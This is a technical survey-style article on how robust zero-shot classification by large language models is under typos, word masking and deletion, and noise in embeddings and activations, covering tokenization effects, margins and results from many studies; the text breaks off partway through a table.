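# Robustness of zero-shot classification in large language models under input perturbation

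## How a language model classifies text zero-shot, and where it can be perturbed

In zero-shot classification, a model assigns a text to one of several named categories from an instruction alone, with no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task. A large language model, a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, can sort film reviews, bank customers' questions or requests to a voice assistant this way. An engineer can change the categories by editing a list. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) recommends the method mainly where labelled data are scarce or the categories change often. Smaller models trained on the specific task are often still more accurate.

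Customers misspell words, software cuts long messages short, and two engineers rarely word an instruction the same way. A classifier's robustness is how well its accuracy holds up under changes like these. To measure it, researchers perturb the text, the instruction or the numbers inside the model by a controlled amount and count how many answers are still right. The result depends a good deal on where the change is made, and the easiest way to see the possible places is to follow one review from prompt to label.

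### From prompt to label scores

Take the review "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." A zero-shot prompt for it could look like this:

```
You are a sentiment classifier for movie reviews.
Choose exactly one of these labels: positive, negative.
Reply with the label only.
Review: I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it.
Label:
```

A zero-shot classification prompt contains a role, a list of labels, an instruction about the format and the text to classify. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, used templates with these parts to test 41 open models on lists of 7 to 150 labels. The model's parameters stay fixed, so everything specific to the task has to come from the prompt.

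A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units a model works with. A common word like "movie" is usually one token, while a misspelling such as "incredibel" usually splits into several, which is part of why typos do more harm than their size suggests. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is in the thousands for most current models.

The embedding is the starting value of a running vector for that token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer of the model then adds to it twice. The attention block moves information between positions: for every token it computes a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction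 in Large Language Models* (2026) is

```
vector after layer L = vector before layer L + attention output + MLP output
```

"Activations" is the collective name for the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer.

After the last layer, only the final position matters for the answer, here the colon after "Label". The model multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities for the next token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the fact that the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every attention and MLP output. Random numbers added to one block's output therefore enter that sum directly, and they also change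 what all later blocks compute.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, processes reviews of this form. Their prompt ended "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model had to continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Nine attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) were mainly responsible for the model's answer. Some copied the sentiment of the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Others copied it from all three words to the final position. Commas played a similar part in a larger model, Pythia-2.8b. Removing the sentiment signal at the commas alone reduced accuracy by 18% on real reviews that the model had previously classified correctly. A perturbation can therefore reduce accuracy by disrupting a token that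 looks irrelevant to a human reader.

### Two ways of reading the answer

The first way is to compare label scores. The experimenter runs the model once and picks whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the larger logit. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classifiers, uses a single letter to stand for each label and applies the softmax to those letters only. Letters are convenient because many label names are several tokens long. "Very positive" and "very negative", for example, can share their first token, so the next-token score cannot separate them and the experimenter has to add up log-probabilities along the whole label. However, Cook and Song found that single-token stand-ins lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

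Summing the log-probabilities of a label's tokens puts long labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the label's probability by another number below one. Dividing the sum by the label's length changes only the arithmetic after the model's last layer, but it can overcorrect. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports zero-shot results for Llama 3.1 8B in which this length normalisation, applied to the same texts, raised macro-F1 on Yahoo questions from 16.2 to 36.0 and lowered it on AG News, a set of news topics, from 58.5 to 17.7. Macro-F1 combines missed and false assignments for each label and averages over labels.

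The second way is to let the model generate text and then search that text for a label. Ganesh and colleagues limited the output to 20 tokens, normalised it and counted anything that matched no label as wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.000 on a voice-assistant dataset because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens before any label appeared. Ganesh and colleagues treat this score as a result of the token limit.

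How much it matters whether the label is read from next-token scores or from generated text seems to depend on the model. In *Beyond the Next Token*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 70B with more than 30 prompts for each of seven datasets. Comparing next-token scores gave a mean accuracy of 53.3%, while searching the generated text gave 46.7%, measured on smaller samples of 256 texts per dataset. One reason they give for the low accuracy of both methods is that the model often begins with a word like "so" or "a" and gives the label later, if at all. Cook and Song used newer models and prompts that specified the format, and got nearly equal results of 72.3% from label scores and 72.4% from parsed text, averaged over nine models and five datasets.

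The distinction between label scoring and free generation matters for robustness even when the two agree on clean inputs. Label scoring always returns one of the labels, while free generation can also return unusable output, so a performance drop measured with free generation mixes wrong labels with missing ones.

### Where perturbations enter

Each stage of the path offers a place to interfere.

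| Entry point | Example on the movie review | Usual measure of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "incredible" becomes "incredibel" | share of characters altered |
| Words | "incredible" disappears, or a placeholder takes its position | share of words altered |
| Instruction | "Choose" becomes "Pick", or the label "positive" becomes "good" | often none; researchers compare several wordings |
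| Embeddings | random numbers change the vector for "incredible" before the first layer | standard deviation of the numbers |
| Activations | random changes to attention and MLP outputs inside the layers | dropout rate or standard deviation |

Noise is any random change. In text, it means random edits. For example, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, replace characters with random ones, raising the probability of replacing each character in steps from 0 to 0.5. Inside the model, experimenters usually add Gaussian noise, random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, to embeddings or activations. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries of an activation vector to zero and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. Masking hides part of the input by deleting words, replacing them with a placeholder or blocking attention to them. The terms overlap,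 since Tao and colleagues use "word dropout" for deleting random words, which is masking by deletion and doesn't involve zeroing activations.

Internal perturbations can be limited to part of the prompt. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) changed the attention and MLP outputs at every layer, but only for the tokens of one target sentence. They did not directly perturb the instruction or the question.

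### The margin

Whether a perturbation changes the answer depends on how far ahead the correct label was. A text's margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and the answer is wrong when the margin is negative. With two labels, the margin is what Tigges and colleagues call the logit difference.

Suppose the movie review gets a logit of 14.2 for "positive" and 11.2 for "negative", a margin of 3. A second review, "Not the disaster I had feared", is also positive but has a margin of only 0.7. If the softmax covers just the two labels, these margins give "positive" a probability of about 95% for the first review and 67% for the second. A perturbation that lowers both margins by 0.9 leaves the first at 2.1, still positive, but takes the second to −0.2, so the model mislabels it as negative. Accuracy before the perturbation does not reflect this difference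 in margin, because both reviews count as correct.

The same account applies to generated text, except that the highest-scoring alternative can be any token in the vocabulary, including the first word of an answer that can't be parsed as a label.

How much a perturbation reduces the margin depends on how it is chosen. A random perturbation follows a fixed procedure that ignores the model's answer. A worst-case or adversarial perturbation comes from a search for a change that causes an error. Deleting a random word from the nine-word movie review removes "incredible" or "enjoyed" two times in nine, whereas an adversary would choose one of those two words.

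For vectors, the gap between random and worst-case perturbations is much larger. If we ignore the final normalisation step, the margin is the dot product of the final vector with *w*, the difference between the two labels' columns. Adding a perturbation *r* to the final vector changes the margin by the dot product of *w* and *r*. The most damaging *r* of a given length points exactly opposite to *w*. When the number of dimensions *d* is large, a random *r* of the same length is nearly perpendicular to *w*, and its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √*d*. With *d* = 4,096, a random perturbation has to be roughly 64 times as long as the most damaging one to flip the same answer.

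Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this √*d* scaling for classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface on which two labels tie) is flat or curves only slightly. They also showed that the factor is √(*d*/*m*) when an adversary can search only a random subspace of *m* dimensions. An adversary limited to such a subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore flip a label with a perturbation about ten times the minimum size. Their experiments used image classifiers, and noise added at an early layer of a language model passes through a lot of nonlinear computation before it reaches the label scores, so √*d* is at best a rough guide for such noise.

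A language model can be much more sensitive to a targeted change in its activations than to a random one. Tigges and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that tracks sentiment. They tested Pythia-2.8b on reviews chosen because the model classified them correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer shrank the logit difference by 71% and cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed both figures by less than 1%. Good accuracy under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can choose the change.

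### Accuracy as strength grows

Clean accuracy is the share of texts the model classifies correctly without perturbation, which are those whose margin starts out positive. Accuracy at a given perturbation strength is the share whose margin is still positive at that strength, and an accuracy curve plots this share against perturbation strength.

In a toy calculation with the two reviews, we can assume that the perturbation shifts each margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. A text with margin *m* then keeps its correct label with probability Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

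| *s* | Margin 0.7 | Margin 3 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 75.8% | 99.9% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 59.2% | 84.1% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 50.9% | 54.0% | 52.5% |

While the shifts are small compared with both margins, the predictions almost never change. As the shifts grow, the model starts to misclassify the text with the narrow margin, and later the one with the wide margin. Eventually the original margins hardly matter and the answer is close to a coin toss. The same formula applies to a text that the model gets wrong on clean input. Its margin is negative, and noise will sometimes make it positive, which is one way a mild perturbation can slightly raise accuracy.

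Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight models by showing them two sentences on different topics, perturbing the model's internal representation of one, and asking an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Choosing between two sentences is closely related to assigning a label to one. Every model started with perfect accuracy and lost it only when the perturbation passed some threshold. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 95% or above up to a dropout rate of 0.46, and Qwen3-32B up to 0.54. Such easy questions presumably leave wide margins, which would explain why accuracy held for so long. On a harder task, it should start to fall earlier.

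Some curves fall from the start. Deleting one word can remove most of a text's margin, so even a low deletion rate will change the predicted labels of a few texts. The curve's shape also depends on what is measured. Tao and colleagues tracked how closely the next-token probabilities of 18 language models agreed before and after text noise, and fitted the agreement with *A*·exp(−*k*ε) + (1 − *A*), where ε is the noise rate, *k* the speed of decay and *A* the part of the agreement that noise can destroy. This curve is steepest at the start. It is compatible with a flat accuracy curve because any shift in the probabilities lowers agreement immediately, while accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero.

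The floor of an accuracy curve is usually near chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. With equally frequent labels, this is one divided by the number of labels, or 50% for two labels and 1.7% for sixty. A model that always gives the same answer also scores at chance level if the labels are equally frequent. Otherwise, its accuracy is the share of texts with that label. With free generation, the floor can be zero.

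The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under perturbation, in percentage points. The relative drop divides this by clean accuracy. Falls from 90% to 72% and from 40% to 22% are both drops of 18 points, but the relative drops are 20% and 45%. Neither measure adjusts for chance accuracy. Tigges and colleagues measured a fall from 100% to 62%, which is a drop of 38 points, or 38% relative. Chance accuracy with two labels is 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%.

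## Typos and other character noise

A small typo can greatly change the tokens a model receives. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is a single token. Inserting an "e" makes it "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. If the writer had omitted "young" from "a young swan", the model would have received only the tokens for "a" and "swan", unchanged.

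A misplaced space can also change how a tokenizer splits a phrase. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). When the space comes one letter too late ("güns ayısı"), the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The last two tokens happen to be Turkish words for "moon" and "heat".

Tokenizers behave this way because their vocabulary is a fixed list of strings, chosen largely by frequency. Most typos are too rare to be included, though a very common one like "teh" may well have its own token if the tokenizer was trained on web text.

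### How many tokens one edit changes

Tao and colleagues measured this damage as a token-edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. Deleting 10% of words gave a distance of about 0.1 for all five tokenizers they tried. Replacing 10% of characters at random gave a distance between 0.66 and 0.86, or 6 to 10 times as large. This ratio falls towards 4 at higher noise rates.

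Part of that ratio arises because the same rate produces more character edits than word edits. At 10%, a sentence of 20 five-letter words has ten letters replaced or two words deleted. On average, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7, so the gap per edit is less than fourfold. Token counts also don't measure how much meaning is lost. At equal token-edit distance, word edits moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as character edits did, presumably because a misspelled word still gives the model some information.

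If re-tokenization makes typos harmful, a model that reads single characters should be less affected by them. Tao and colleagues tested this with sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into one vector so that meanings can be compared. They trained four encoders with the same recipe. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT read ordinary tokens, and CANINE reads characters. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on unaltered text in a sentence-similarity benchmark, while the other three kept 49% to 55%. When words were deleted instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

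Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizer, with the same architecture, training data and initialisation. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice sentence completions, such as "The capital of France is", after native speakers had altered the text in realistic ways. The model with the ByT5 tokenizer, which reads raw bytes, lost 4% of its clean accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11% across the models. But on a broader set of English noise (typos, scanning errors, wrong spaces) it lost 14%, hardly better than the average of 15%. The model with TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 multi-character tokens, did best on this broader set, losing 10%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because TokenMonster encodes a word in nearly the same way whether or not it is capitalised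 or has a space in front.

Reading characters or bytes therefore helps against some misspellings, but other methods help too. In the same experiment, the 14 models lost an average of 53% of their clean accuracy when the text used decorative Unicode letters, such as letters in circles. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer first converts decorative characters to plain ones.

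### Shifts in next-token probabilities

Tao and colleagues fitted decay curves to language models' next-token probabilities, not their classification accuracy. They used 1,000 sentences from five datasets, including news, film reviews and encyclopedia text. They tested 18 decoder-only models (models that predict each token from the ones before it) from nine families, ranging from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They applied four kinds of noise, each at 13 rates between 0 and 0.5: random character replacement, word dropout, typos that hit a neighbouring key, and scanning errors such as "rn" read as "m".

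The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean probabilities *P* and the noisy ones *Q*:

```
JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),   where M = (P + Q) / 2
KL(P ‖ M) = sum over tokens of P · ln(P / M)
```

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Agreement is defined as 1 − JS, and the curve fitted to it is *A*·exp(−*k*ε) + (1 − *A*). *A* ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across models. For a model with *A* = 0.6, agreement starts at 1 and levels off near 0.4 as noise increases.

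The models' curves nearly coincide under word dropout but differ more under character noise. Tao and colleagues measured the spread at each noise rate as the standard deviation across models divided by the mean, then averaged it over the rates. The average spread was 2.0% for word dropout (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.3%) and 4.8% for random character replacement (3.3% to 5.8%). They also tested keyboard typos, scanning errors and swapped neighbouring letters on eight of the models and found spreads of 4.6% to 5.5%.

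Their explanation is that tokenizers split a misspelled word differently, whereas a deleted word is missing from the input whichever tokenizer is used. The best evidence again comes from the sentence encoders. The spread across nine of them was 14.2% under character noise, but 5.6% and 8.6% within groups that share a tokenizer.

Language models differ somewhat more in their responses to character noise than to word dropout. Because JS cannot exceed 0.69, agreement never falls below 0.31, which compresses differences between models. When Tao and colleagues instead divided each model's JS by the level at which it saturates, the spread between models was 5.7% for word dropout and 7.0% for character noise, a ratio of 1.2 rather than 2.4. They also found that differences between models explained only 0.7% of the variation in single sentences' responses to word dropout and 4.6% for character noise.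 The choice of sentence and the random choice of which letters to change mattered far more. As a result, the average curve of the other models predicted a left-out model's response to character noise with a mean error of 3.5%.

JS divergence does not translate directly into classification errors. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "positive" and "negative", and a typo moves the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60. The JS divergence is 0.063 and the label stays the same. If another typo moves the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005, but the label flips.

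The ranking of models can also depend on whether divergence or accuracy is measured. With 10% of characters replaced, Llama 2 7B had the lowest divergence of the 18 models, 0.24. The largest models, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, had the highest, 0.36, and would rank as the least robust by this measure. But when Tsuji and colleagues measured accuracy on misspelled text, larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family.

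### Accuracy by noise rate, and training on noisy text

In a smaller experiment, Tao and colleagues measured classification accuracy to test whether training on noisy text helps. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on either clean text or text with character noise in some of the inputs, using the answer to the clean input as the target. For the 7-billion-parameter model they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here about 0.5% of the total. Because of the fine-tuning, these are not strictly zero-shot results, but they are among the few that give accuracy at several noise rates. AG News has four news topics and SST-2 has two sentiment labels. The columns give the share of characters replaced.

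| Model and task | Trained on | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG News | clean text | 67% | 68% | 67% | 62% | 46% |
| | noisy text | 68% | 65% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | clean text | 90% | 85% | 79% | 71% | 57% |
| | noisy text | 87% | 83% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| 7B, AG News | clean text | 76% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| | noisy text | 72% | 73% | 73% | 71% | 66% |
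| 7B, SST-2 | clean text | 91% | 88% | 83% | 71% | 55% |
| | noisy text | 91% | 89% | 88% | 77% | 74% |

The 7B model trained on clean text classifies news topics as accurately with a fifth of the characters replaced as with none, but its accuracy falls by 15 points as more are replaced. On sentiment, its accuracy falls from the first increase in noise and is near chance when 30% of the characters are replaced. A likely reason is that many words in a news text indicate its topic, so some of them survive, while the sentiment of a short review can depend on one adjective.

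*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages deviate from standard spelling. If each letter of a five-letter word changes independently, a replacement rate of 0.056 alters a quarter of the words, a rate of 0.1 alters 41%, and a rate of 0.3 alters 83%. Ordinary messy text is therefore closest to the 0.05 column of the table, where the models trained on clean text lost 3 to 5 points on sentiment and nothing on news topics.

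Training on noisy text raised accuracy most at the highest noise rate, by 19 points for the 7B model on SST-2 and 13 points for the 1.5B model on AG News. Tao and colleagues highlight these two runs and describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged, which is true only of these two. On AG News, the 7B model lost 4 points on clean text and remained less accurate than the same model trained on clean text up to a noise rate of 0.2. On SST-2, the 1.5B model lost 3 points on clean text and was more accurate than its clean-trained counterpart only at 0.3. For text with a few typos, noisy training improved accuracy slightly in one of the four runs and reduced it in the other three.

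The effect on next-token probabilities was more uniform. In a separate panel of models, training on noisy text cut the average JS divergence at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. It had little effect on the divergence under word dropout, which fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The spread among models under character noise also rose, from 4.9% to about 12%.

Other accuracy results are mostly similar, though the set-ups differ. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on four sentiment datasets with increasing amounts of typos, swapped letters and deleted words. Accuracy fell significantly on all four, most steeply on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars and least on IMDB film reviews with two labels. They point out that guessing gives 20% on Yelp and 50% on IMDB, so accuracy on Yelp has further to fall. Each prompt contained 20 worked examples, so these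 were not zero-shot tests, and because the types of noise were mixed, we can't tell how much of the decline is due to typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), performance fell steadily as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, but it fell less on judging whether one sentence follows from another than on mathematical reasoning. In the zero-shot intent tests by Ganesh and colleagues, typos were the most damaging of four kinds of input noise.

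### How a model recovers a misspelled word

Models still answer most lightly misspelled prompts correctly, so something in the computation must compensate for the broken tokens. This compensation is easiest to study in correctly spelled words that are split into the wrong tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and fed each to the model in two pieces. Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. Splitting "folder" into "fo" + "lder" gave a vector very close to that of the intact word, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 would mean the same direction), but splitting "food" into "fo" + "od" gave a similarity of only 0.51.

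They then copied the output of single components from a successful run into a failed one, to see which component carries the missing information. The model assembles the word mostly in its second layer. The attention block there sends a signal about the first piece to the position of the second, and the MLP combines that signal with the second piece. When this fails, the model can misread the text badly. After "advance" + "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

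Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed whole questions to three models letter by letter. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B lost 2 to 9 points, Gemma 2 9B lost 4 to 8, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. To find out whether the models rebuild words, they compared the vector at each letter with the model's token embeddings and measured the share of original tokens that appeared among the five best matches. At the best layer, this share was about 96% for Gemma, 51% to 55% for Qwen and 56% to 71% for Llama.

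Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, since only about a quarter of Llama's words were recoverable in the early layers and most of the rest appeared much later. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the direction of each recovered word from the vectors at its letters. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in an early layer and barely changed when they started in a late one. It also fell when they blocked attention between letters of the same word in the early layers. Recovering a word late apparently helps little because the model has already done most of the processing that needed it.

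A typo is harder to handle than a split because some of the letters are wrong. Tsuji and colleagues searched ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for the neurons and attention heads that handle typos. The task was to name a word from its dictionary definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept 1,000 or 5,000 definitions that it answered correctly. They then inserted a random letter or digit into each of the 1 to 16 tokens that mattered most for the answer. Because the typos targeted these tokens, the accuracy losses are probably larger than randomly placed typos would cause.

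A single typo lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 2B, 93% for the 9B model and 95% for the 27B model. Accuracy continued to fall with more typos, but more slowly in the larger models.

To separate the typo from the mere splitting of a token, they also prepared correctly spelled versions with the same number of tokens, such as "a / y / oung / swan". Each neuron (one unit inside an MLP) then got a score:

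```
score = activation on typos − max(activation on clean text, activation on split text)
```

The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores are the "typo neurons". All the models had many of them in the middle layers, where a model draws on the wider context. Gemma 2 had more in the early layers, and the other two families had more in the late ones. In Gemma 2, more typo neurons were active around the early middle layers when the model answered correctly despite the typo than when it failed.

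Switching off the typo neurons shows how much depends on them. These are accuracies for Gemma 2, with an equal number of random neurons for comparison:

| Model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2B | one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9B | clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9B | one typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27B | clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
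| 27B | one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The neurons clearly matter, but not only for typos. Switching them off lowered the 2B model's results by 16 points on clean text and 13 on typos, and the larger models also lost at least as much on clean text as on typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the same neurons help with grammar and word forms in general. They also warn that a neuron can score high either because the typo disrupts it or because it repairs the typo.

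The evidence for special "typo heads" is weaker. The heads that responded most distinctively to typos spread their attention widely over the prompt. However, in the 9B and 27B models, switching them off reduced accuracy on misspelled text less than switching off the same number of random heads. It reduced accuracy more only in the 2B model, to 75% compared with 80% for random heads.

### Typing in Japanese and Korean

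In Japanese, the typo a reader sees often differs from the mistake the writer made while typing. People usually type the sound of a word in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor converts it into characters. For example, "sanka" becomes the characters for "participation". If the writer types "sanak" by mistake, the software produces a meaningless mixture with a Latin "k" at the end. Even after typing "sanka" correctly, the writer may pick the characters for "oxidation", which have the same sound.

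Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five types of such errors in 384 four-choice questions by altering 10% of the eligible characters or words. They tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters and included five worked examples in the prompt, so this test was not zero-shot either.

| Error | Mean accuracy |
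|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One wrong key before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |

A wrong-key typo lowered individual models' accuracy by 2 to 10 points. The weakest model had the smallest drop, but it scored only 35% on clean questions, where chance is 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

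The wrong-word errors were also harmless, which is more surprising because they put a real but unrelated word into the question. In one case "currently" became "original sin", but the rest of the question made the answer clear, and the model still picked the right game console. There may also have been fewer places for these errors to occur, because they came from a fixed list of words that sound the same, whereas key errors can occur almost anywhere in a Japanese sentence.

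Written Korean syllables are blocks of two or more letters, called jamo, so a typo can turn one valid syllable into another or break the block apart. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such typos on 35,030 four-choice exam questions, with errors in 5% to 25% of the syllables. The task is close to zero-shot classification, since the model chooses from a short list without examples. Accuracy fell with each increase in the error rate for all four models. The largest drop was 10 percentage points, for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B at the 25% rate. This model scored 47.2% on clean questions, so it lost 45% of its advantage over guessing. Deleting spaces had almost no effect on accuracy.

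Lee and Lee also found that a linear classifier trained on the models' activations at the last token could tell misspelled questions from clean ones, even for a type of typo that was not in its training data. Given one question of each kind, it ranked the misspelled one higher 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. But telling the model in the prompt to expect typos changed accuracy on misspelled questions by at most 1.2 points in either direction. Running a Korean grammar corrector first was no better, and the corrector sometimes rewrote a badly damaged question into a fluent one with a different meaning.

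Reasoning step by step before answering raised the models' accuracy on misspelled exam questions by 1 to 7 points. It also raised accuracy on clean questions, often by more. For Qwen3 4B, the drop caused by scrambled jamo, averaged over the five error rates, was 4.1 points with direct answers and 6.2 points with reasoning. The drop also grew in two of the other three models and shrank only in EXAONE 7.8B.

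## Masking, deleting and reordering words

Besides misspelling words, researchers can hide a word completely, or keep every word but scramble the order. Here are the four usual operations, applied to the movie review. Reordering affects the whole review, while the others affect only the word "incredible".

| Operation | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | I thought this movie was, I enjoyed it. |
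| Placeholder | I thought this movie was ____, I enjoyed it. |
| Blocked attention | the full review, but other tokens cannot draw on "incredible" |
| Reordering | movie I it incredible was this enjoyed thought I |

When a word is deleted, the model may get no sign that anything is missing. Deleting "not" from "This film is not good", for example, leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking replaces the word with a placeholder, which shows where the word was and keeps the remaining words in their original positions.

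To block attention, the experimenter sets chosen attention weights inside the model to zero so that information cannot pass between certain tokens. In one letter-by-letter test, Yang and colleagues blocked attention only among the letters of "France", in a prompt that the model should have completed with "Paris". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to about 0.18, and much of the rest went to Rome, Berlin, Madrid and London. The model still produced a capital city, but most of the information about which country was lost.

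### Mask tokens

BERT and related models, such as RoBERTa, learn language by predicting missing words from the context on both sides. During training, a special token, [MASK], replaces some words, so masked text resembles the input these models were trained on. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, chose this token for that reason, since the classifier can partly recover the missing words.

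Most generative models learn only to predict the next token. They usually have no mask token, so the tokenizer splits a placeholder such as "[MASK]" into brackets and letters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, argue that large language models handle randomly masked text poorly because their training does not prepare them for it.

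Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested masking with Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They made many copies of each text, replaced 5% of the words in each copy with placeholders, and took the most common label. On SST-2, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 89% on the intact texts to 84% with the placeholders left in. When Alpaca filled the gaps before classifying, accuracy was 90%. On AG News, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy was 85% on the intact texts, 82% with the placeholders and 84% with the gaps filled.

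Replacing words with synonyms, which leaves no placeholder, also lowered accuracy, to 85% on SST-2 and 83% on AG News, so the unfamiliar token is probably not the whole explanation. The samples were also small, at 200 texts per dataset, so a one-point difference in accuracy is two texts.

### Redundancy

Hiding a word reduces accuracy less when other words point to the same label. Suppose an experimenter deletes each word independently with probability 0.3, and a text with two possible labels has only one word that identifies the right one. If the model guesses whenever that word is deleted, it is wrong half of those times, so accuracy drops by 15 percentage points. If the text has three words that are each enough to identify the label, all three are deleted only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and accuracy drops by 1.35 points.

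For a deletion probability *p* and *k* such words, the drop is half of *p* to the power *k*. Starting from perfect accuracy, this gives:

| Deletion probability | One decisive word | Three decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| 0.7 | 65.0% | 82.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.0% | 63.6% |

When a text contains one decisive word, accuracy falls linearly as more words are dropped, but when it contains three, accuracy barely changes at first and then falls quickly. This redundancy is a property of the text, which may partly explain why different models respond so similarly to word dropout.

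The calculation assumes that a model guesses when it has no evidence. If the deleted word is "not", the remaining text may point clearly to the wrong label, in which case the drop is closer to 30 points than to 15.

Some task descriptions are highly redundant. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested language models on writing programs, not on classification, and deleted more and more words from the descriptions. As long as the function's name remained, the models that answered without reasoning first solved at least 80% of the tasks. When the name was also hidden, each of the first seven deletion steps lowered the share of tasks solved by only 1 to 4 points, and performance collapsed only after about 80% of the words were gone.

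### Stopwords and punctuation

Articles, commas and words like "and" seem the safest things to remove. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed stopwords (common function words, including articles) and punctuation from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and tested four models without worked examples. For the last column, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation marks it judged unnecessary for the meaning.

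| Model | Intact | No stopwords | No punctuation | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
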